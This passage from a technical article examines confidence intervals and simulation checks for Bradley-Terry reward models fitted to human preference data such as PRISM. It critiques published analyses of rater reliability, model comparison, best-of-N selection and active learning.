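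Simulated raters with the same error rate can still behave differently. A rater who reverses a quarter of all answers at random has an error rate of 25%, and so does a rater with reliability 1.1 who judges only pairs with a reward difference of 1. The second rater would make fewer errors on pairs with larger reward differences, but the first would still have an error rate of 25%.

How often simulated raters label correctly depends as much on the scale of the rewards as on the noise setting. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats the scores of an existing "golden" reward model as the truth and makes a label correct with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the absolute difference between the two responses' scores and β is 1 by default. With β = 1, about 99% of labels are correct if the scores typically differ by 5, but only about 55% are if they typically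 differ by 0.2.

A noise setting can also be much milder than it looks. In *ABC-Align* (2026), the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, with weights and features drawn from standard normal distributions, and the simulated raters add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the reward difference. By the paper's formulas, the reward difference has a standard deviation of about √40 = 6.3, so the noise reverses only about 2.5% of the labels, although the paper describes about 30% of pairs as ambiguous at this noise level. Morris and colleagues recommend generating one very large dataset before the main run and confirming that it has the intended properties, which would catch this problem.

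Language models can also simulate raters. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used a pool of them to compare answers and checked their choices against people's. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time, compared with 64% and 63% for the simulated raters. The variance of the pool's choices also matched that of people's choices.

This is good evidence that the pool reproduces average tastes, but confidence intervals depend on how tastes vary between people. A share of 64%, like the 73 votes in 100 in the first example, can come from raters who all lean the same way or from a divided pool. To test whether simulated raters are suitable, an analyst would have to compare repeated choices by individual people with repeated choices by individual simulated raters.

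### Simulating from the real dataset

The most relevant simulation for a particular dataset keeps everything except the choices. With PRISM, an analyst would keep the real prompts, answers, rater backgrounds and numbers of comparisons per person, treat a fitted reward as the truth, and simulate new choices from it. The analyst would then refit the model to each new set of choices and check how often its intervals contain the known rewards. This would include all 2,085 parameters and the real links between raters and topics, unlike the small simulation by Liu and colleagues.

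The analyst should scale down the fitted rewards before simulating choices from them, because a model with many features tends to exaggerate the differences between answers, which would make the simulated raters too consistent. The analyst can reduce the scale until a model refitted to the simulated choices predicts new ones about as well as the original model predicts real ones. For example, Raj's reward model predicted 64% of choices by new PRISM participants. The true rewards would presumably predict more, but a simulation in which they predicted 95% would be too easy.

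The simulation also needs differences between raters that their backgrounds do not explain, such as a personal weight on length for each rater. Without them, it would again assume that the fitted model is right. The per-rater variance estimates from a random-effects fit can supply a plausible size for these differences, and running the simulation at half and twice that size would show how much the coverage depends on it. Raj checked his shrinkage method in a similar way, using a simulation calibrated to PRISM, and found that estimating the spread of slopes from the data increased the error by only about 0.2% compared with knowing it. That result is about the accuracy of the shrunken slopes, not the coverage of their intervals.

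Large models limit the number of repetitions, because each repetition requires refitting the model. With 200 refits, the Monte Carlo standard error at 95% coverage is 1.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 95% from 88% but not from 93%. Checking thousands of answer pairs in each refit shows which kinds of pairs have the worst coverage, such as those on topics that few raters asked about. It does not make up for having few refits, because the errors for all pairs in a refit come from the same estimated weights.

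## Using the intervals on real preference data

Liu and colleagues applied the joint model to PRISM and used its intervals to describe raters, compare two language models and pick the best of several answers. They trained it on 80% (about 33,800) of the 42,306 comparisons from the conversations' first turns. OPT-1.3b, a small language model from Meta, supplied the 2,048 features. In the joint model, raters' reliability depended on survey variables such as age, religion and familiarity with language models, mostly coded as yes or no.

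### Which raters look reliable

The table shows the 12 reliability coefficients that Liu and colleagues selected for publication. The last column gives each coefficient divided by the half-width of its interval, which is how many times wider the interval would have to be to reach zero.

| Group | Coefficient | 95% interval | Widening needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 35 to 44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 | 42 times |
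| Age 45 to 54 | 0.252 | 0.247 to 0.257 | 50 times |
| Age 55 to 64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 | 47 times |
| Male | 0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 | 15 times |
| Located in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 | 18 times |
| Never married | 0.130 | 0.126 to 0.134 | 33 times |
| Full-time employment | 0.024 | 0.019 to 0.030 | 4.4 times |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 | 1.8 times |
| Education: other | −0.050 | −0.060 to −0.041 | 5.3 times |
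| Religion: other | −0.035 | −0.048 to −0.023 | 2.8 times |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 | 29 times |
| Unsure about having used them directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 | 9.3 times |

Fluent English has a tiny effect on the reliability of judgements, even if Liu and colleagues are right that it improves them. For a rater whose reliability is otherwise 1, adding the 0.009 for fluent English raises the chance of picking the better of two answers from 73.1% to 73.3%, when their rewards differ by 1. Adding the 0.283 for ages 55 to 64 raises it to 78.3%. Both calculations use the scale as published, although it depends on the choice of the first survey variable as ψ₀.

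A positive coefficient also has explanations other than careful judgement. If older raters' tastes are closer to the fitted reward, the model will estimate them to be more reliable. How people use the slider may matter too. If a rater scores all four answers between 48 and 52, a slight movement of the hand could reverse the resulting comparisons, yet they count as much as a choice between 10 and 90. Repeating the analysis without pairs whose scores differ by fewer than, say, five points would show how much these close comparisons affect the coefficients.

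### Are these intervals wide enough?

The intervals look too narrow even if all comparisons are independent. A comparison by a member of a group carries P(1 − P)Δ² units of information about the group's coefficient, where Δ is the reward difference. Since P(1 − P) is at most 0.25, this cannot exceed Δ²/4. The interval for ages 35 to 44 implies a standard error of 0.0023, and therefore about 190,000 units of information. That is an average of 5.6 units per training comparison, which would require a typical reward difference of at least 4.7. The difference would have to be even larger because only comparisons by raters in this age group contribute information.

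Such large differences are implausible. The two examples that Liu and colleagues print have differences of 0.02 and 1.55, and Raj's reward model predicted only 64% of choices by new PRISM participants. If the typical difference were 1, the standard error would be at least 0.011, almost five times the published value. For a group that made a fifth of the comparisons, it would be at least 0.024. The published numbers are not enough to identify the source of the discrepancy.

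The comparisons are not independent either. Each rater made about 30, of which about 24 are in the training data. About five come from each opening prompt, and those are all derived from one set of slider positions. If every rater made 24 comparisons, the design effect could widen the intervals by a factor of at most √24, or about 4.9. A correlation of 0.1 between one rater's contributions would widen them by a factor of 1.8, which is about enough for the interval for English fluency to reach zero. The intervals for the age groups would still exclude zero after any such correction, if it were the only one applied. Kirk and colleagues clustered the standard errors by participant when they regressed prompt topics on participants' backgrounds.

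The shared slider positions also affect the test data. If the data was split by individual comparison, almost every test comparison had another from the same prompt in the training data. When A beat B and B beat C in training, A must also beat C. Held-out accuracy would then overstate accuracy on new raters and new prompts. Liu and colleagues also used the held-out data to choose the training settings.

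PRISM has 16 training comparisons per parameter, which is already few for the large-sample theory. A larger language model would lower that number. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 12,288 features for GPT-3, which would leave fewer than three comparisons for each.

The theory also assumes that the fit has converged. Twenty passes in batches of 32 make about 21,000 steps, and at a learning rate of 0.00005 the step sizes add up to only 1.06. With plain gradient steps, as in the published algorithm, the distance to the best fit is multiplied by about e^(−1.06λ), where λ is the information per comparison in a given direction. If λ were 5.6, the fit would be practically complete. But for a group with a fifth of the raters and reward differences near 1, λ is about 0.04, and the coefficient would have moved only 4% of the way from its starting value to the best fit. An adaptive optimizer such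 as Adam, which rescales each step, could have moved it much further. Continuing the training until the coefficients stop changing would show whether the original fit had converged.

More trustworthy intervals are not hard to compute, because the features stay fixed and only the weights need refitting. An analyst could first reduce the 2,048 features to the 100 combinations that vary most, train to convergence, and then resample whole raters a few hundred times. Each of the 100 features would then have roughly 340 training comparisons and 14 raters. The reward would be cruder, so the analyst should check that predictions for held-out raters do not get noticeably worse.

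### Background explains little about individual raters

Raj found a much weaker link between PRISM participants' backgrounds and how they judge. Raj tested six traits for effects on raters' slopes and offsets. Only gender's effect on the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. No trait, including age, had a clear effect on the slopes.

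Raj's slope measures how many points a rater's score rises per unit of reward, whereas reliability also depends on how noisy the scores are. If one rater has twice the slope and twice the noise of another, both will choose the better answer equally often. Background could therefore affect reliability without affecting the slope. The one effect Raj found was on the offset, which cancels in every comparison and so doesn't affect reliability.

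A coefficient can also be clearly different from zero and still explain very little. Suppose that reliabilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that 10% of raters are aged 55 to 64. An effect of 0.283 for that group explains about 3% of the variance in reliability, and an effect of 0.009 for fluent English explains less than 0.01%. With 1,394 raters and correction for 12 tests, Raj's test would detect a two-group trait that explains 1% of the variance about 80% of the time, so it had a reasonable chance of finding the larger effect.

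Together, the results give little support for using raters' backgrounds in place of their individual reliability. They lack a direct comparison on PRISM between a pooled fit, a model that predicts reliability from background, and a model that adds a separate deviation for each rater to that prediction. Liu and colleagues do not report how well their model predicts choices compared with a pooled fit. If background improved predictions for new raters by only a fraction of a percentage point, the coefficients would have little practical use, even with narrow intervals.

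### Comparing two language models

Liu and colleagues next compared two language models, zephyr-7b-beta and dolly-v2-7b, on 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm's evaluation set. Each model answered every prompt once. Zephyr won a prompt if the 95% interval for the reward difference lay above zero and lost if it lay below zero. Otherwise the result was a tie, worth half a point. Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%. Liu and colleagues present the comparison as a demonstration of the method, not a judgment of the models.

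The win rate is hard to interpret without the number of ties, which Liu and colleagues do not give. It corresponds to 405.5 points out of 805, so wins exceeded losses by exactly six. That could be six wins, no losses and 799 ties, which would mean the reward model hardly ever distinguished the answers. It could also be 405 wins, 399 losses and one tie, which would mean the model nearly always found a clear difference.

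That number depends strongly on the variance formula and on whether one corrects for testing 805 prompts. Liu and colleagues added the variances of the two rewards, which ignores the error the rewards share. The simplest correction for testing many prompts replaces the multiplier 1.96 with about 4.0. The table shows the effect of both choices in an invented example, where the estimated differences across prompts have a mean of 0.3 in favour of the first model and a standard deviation of 1. The intervals in the published examples have a half-width of 1.16.

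| Interval | Half-width | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, higher estimate wins | 0 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0% | 61.8% |
| Half the published width | 0.58 | 39.0% | 18.9% | 42.1% | 60.0% |
| Published width | 1.16 | 19.5% | 7.2% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| Adding standard errors instead of variances | 1.64 | 9.0% | 2.6% | 88.4% | 53.2% |
| Published width, corrected for 805 tests | 2.37 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 97.7% | 50.8% |

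The estimates are the same in every row, but wider intervals move the win rate closer to 50%. A win rate near 50% is therefore no evidence that two models are equally good.

Without a correction, some of the wins and losses are false. If both answers to every prompt had equal rewards, about 40 of the 805 intervals would exclude zero by chance. If the errors were independent, wins minus losses would then have a standard deviation of about 6, as large as the difference Liu and colleagues found. But the errors are correlated, because all 805 intervals use the same estimated weights. If the weight on a feature typical of Zephyr's answers is too high, most of the false results will favour Zephyr.

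Even with the exact variance formula, the intervals could be wide. For a logistic regression with p features and n comparisons, the variance of the fitted log-odds, averaged over the training pairs, is roughly p/(nP(1 − P)). With 2,048 features, 33,800 comparisons and P(1 − P) of about 0.22, the variance is 0.28, so a typical 95% interval extends about 1.03 log-odds on each side. If the model predicts that 60% of raters prefer an answer, the interval runs from 35% to 81%.

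One interval for the average difference avoids both the ties and the multiple tests. In a linear model, the average reward difference over the prompts is θᵀz̄, where z̄ is the average of the feature differences. Its standard error is

√(z̄ᵀSz̄/n + s²/805),

where S is the inverse of the effective information per comparison and s is the standard deviation of the estimated differences across prompts. The first term is the error in the reward weights, and the second allows for the choice of prompts. If s were 1, the second term alone would give a standard error of 0.035. Errors that vary from prompt to prompt largely cancel in z̄, so the average can be precise even when almost every single comparison is a tie.

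Neither method accounts for the possibility that the reward model misses something important about an answer. In one printed example, Zephyr and Dolly each reviewed a science fiction film. Dolly's review names Will Smith as the lead actor of *Alita: Battle Angel*, a film he is not in, yet the estimated rewards are almost equal, at 0.494 for Zephyr and 0.472 for Dolly. The interval reflects uncertainty about the weights, not about whether the features capture factual errors. Both reviews are also much longer than PRISM's 50-word limit on answers, so the reward model is extrapolating, and its intervals are valid only if the linear formula still holds for long answers.

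### Picking the answer with the highest lower bound

In best-of-N sampling, the answer with the highest estimated reward is often one whose reward the model has overestimated. If 128 answers were equally good and their estimates had independent errors, the highest estimate would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the answer with the highest lower confidence bound,

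r̂ − q√(φᵀSφ/n),

where r̂ is the estimated reward, φ is the answer's features and q is a multiplier such as 1.96. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.5, and another has 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1. Their lower bounds are 0.22 and 0.80, so the rule picks the second. If all the standard errors were equal, it would pick the same answer as before.

The rule limits the loss in reward if all the intervals contain the true rewards at once. The chosen answer's true reward is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best answer's lower bound. That bound is at most one full interval width below the best answer's true reward, so the loss is at most 2q standard errors of the best answer, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The data need to cover the best answers well but need not cover the bad ones. However, the multiplier q has to be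 large, about 46 for all possible answers in a model with 2,048 weights, as calculated earlier.

The published theorem has a factor of 3 instead of 2. It also averages the features of the best answers over prompts before computing the standard error, which can give a smaller result than the argument above supports. If the best answers to two prompts had opposite features, their average would be zero, and so would the theorem's bound on the loss. Averaging the standard errors instead avoids this.

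To test the rule, Liu and colleagues used another language model, mistral-7b-sft-beta, to generate 128 answers to each of the 805 prompts. They selected answers with the PRISM reward model and scored the chosen ones with a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores they treated as the truth. They also tried three existing versions of best-of-N. Two penalize answers that are unusual for the language model, measured by the Wasserstein distance or the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the third penalizes short answers. The last three columns show how much the lower bound changed each version's score.

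| N | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound | Gain | Gain with Wasserstein penalty | Gain with KL penalty | Gain with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | +1.7 | −1.2 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +0.3 | +3.3 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | +5.7 | +12.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +4.3 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | +5.5 | +3.4 | −1.1 | +0.8 |

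The lower bound improved the score in 17 of 20 settings, but the median gain was less than 1%. Liu and colleagues give no standard errors. If the gain for a single prompt had a standard deviation of 100 points, the average over 805 prompts would have a standard error of 3.5, and only the gain of 12.0 would be clearly different from zero. The 20 settings are also not independent tests, because they share the same prompts, reward model and language model.

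The fall in scores at large N is more striking than the gains. Between N = 40 and N = 128, the scores of the ordinary method and the lower-bound method both dropped by 50 points. Giving the PRISM reward model more answers to choose from made its choices worse, at least as scored by Eurus, and the lower bound did almost nothing to prevent this. Stopping at 40 answers would have helped about nine times as much as switching to the lower bound at 128. The Wasserstein penalty alone also helped far more than the lower bound, raising the score at N = 128 from 244.3 to 342.5.

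One likely reason is that the interval covers only sampling error, while the selection exploits every kind of error in the reward model. The arbitrary origin of the feature space may also matter, because moving it can change which answer has the highest lower bound. Measuring all rewards relative to a reference answer at least makes the choice of origin explicit. Eurus is also an imperfect standard, because its training data reflect different preferences from those of PRISM's participants.

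### Choosing comparisons and raters by information

The same information matrix can guide data collection. *Dual active learning*, by Liu and colleagues, chooses both the next pair of answers and the rater who will judge it. It aims for a D-optimal design, one that maximizes the determinant of the Fisher information and so minimizes the volume of the joint confidence region for the reward weights. After a small initial sample, the method repeats four steps:

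1. Use the current estimate to predict how informative each possible combination of pair and rater would be.
2. Select the combination that increases the determinant most.
3. Ask that rater to compare the two answers.
4. Refit the reward.

The second step is simple to compute because the new comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + b²P(1 − P)V, where V is the current variance of the estimated reward difference and b is the rater's reliability. The method therefore favours pairs with wide intervals and uncertain outcomes. The table gives b²P(1 − P)V for two pairs and three raters.

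| Pair | Estimated difference | V | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 1 | Reliability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Second | 3 | 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

The most reliable rater is the best choice for the first pair but the least informative of the three for the second, because that rater's choice on the second pair is almost certain in advance. Information is greatest when reliability times the reward difference is about 2.4, which means the rater is right 92% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to include non-lawyers when collecting judgements of legal answers. Their argument depends on less reliable raters making errors that follow the logistic curve. If non-lawyers share a misconception, their judgements will bias the fit.

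Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimates are asymptotically normal with the D-optimal variance, so ordinary large-sample intervals remain valid even though earlier answers influence later questions. They assume a correct reward model, a fixed number of features and known reliabilities.

In a simulation with five features and 1,000 comparisons, the average error in the weights was 3.30 with random selection, 2.16 when the method chose only raters, 1.48 when it chose only comparisons and 1.25 when it chose both. The order is as expected, but setting all the weights to zero would have given an error no higher than 1.25, so the candidate pairs must have been very uninformative.

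The PRISM experiment used the same 42,306 comparisons, with 14 groups of raters, 22 topics and a budget of 5,000 labels. The features came from Gemma-7b-it. Liu and colleagues evaluated each reward model by using it to pick one of the two to four answers to each prompt, then averaging the scores participants had given the chosen answers.

| What the method chose | Score with batches of 50 | Score with batches of 100 |
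|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and raters | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Raters only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Comparisons only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Choosing both improved the score by 1.0 or 0.5 points on a 100-point scale. Liu and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for both gains. But batch size should not matter when selection is random, and the two random results differ by 0.57 points, which is more than the smaller gain. Unless batch size also changed how the models were trained, the results vary more between runs than the p-values imply. Choosing comparisons alone did slightly worse than random selection in both columns, the opposite of the simulation result.

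The gains on other test sets were larger but uneven. With batches of 50, accuracy on an easy set of general instructions was 90.6%, compared with 79.0% for random selection. Accuracy on six programming languages ranged from 56% to 63%, compared with 53% to 58% for random selection.

The PRISM experiment also differs from real data collection. The method requires the reliabilities before it starts, and Liu and colleagues estimated them from preference data that did not count towards the 5,000 labels. Only the participant who wrote a prompt judged its answers, so PRISM has no data on what a different rater would have chosen. There are also fewer than two labels for each of the 3,072 features, and an unpenalized logistic regression usually has no finite solution at that ratio. The experiment can test whether the selected data improve predictions, but it gives no support for the intervals.

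### Active selection with crowd-sourced labels

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, September 2026) reports a less encouraging result. It tested five ways of estimating a neural reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, on comparisons between short clips of simulated robots and other control tasks. The comparisons were chosen to maximize *expected information gain*, the amount by which a rater's answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward model. If two equally plausible models give A a 90% and a 10% chance of winning, the expected gain is 0.53 bits, because the answer will favour one model over the other. If both give A a 50% chance, the expected gain is zero, although the answer is just as hard to predict.

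In the main experiments, a single simulated rater labelled 60 selected comparisons in each of 12 tasks. Three of the five methods learned significantly faster with active selection than with random selection, and the ensemble improved most. Zhou and Biyik's new method gained little from active selection (p = 0.077), and dropout did slightly worse with it.

They then repeated the test with crowd-sourced human labels, and active selection did not beat random selection for any of the five methods. None of the reward models predicted the human choices well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the raters' preferences differed, so no single reward could fit them. They did not test this explanation, and careless labels could have had a similar effect. The experiment had five runs per task and used small networks, so it does not rule out gains for language models.

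Their explanation fits a more general problem with active selection, which relies on the current model to decide which questions are informative. If the model is wrong, it can use up the budget on the wrong questions. Active selection also changes the mix of pairs in the data. When raters want different things, the limit of a pooled fit depends on that mix, so two selection rules can lead to different rewards even with unlimited data. An interval computed afterwards would be centred on whichever reward resulted from the selected pairs.

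An analyst can guard against this by choosing part of the sample, perhaps a fifth, at random from the prompts and raters of interest. Because the mix of these comparisons is known, the analyst can use them to check whether the model's predicted probabilities are right for that population. If a model trained on actively selected comparisons predicts held-out random comparisons no better than a model trained on the same number of random ones, there is no reason to keep selecting actively.
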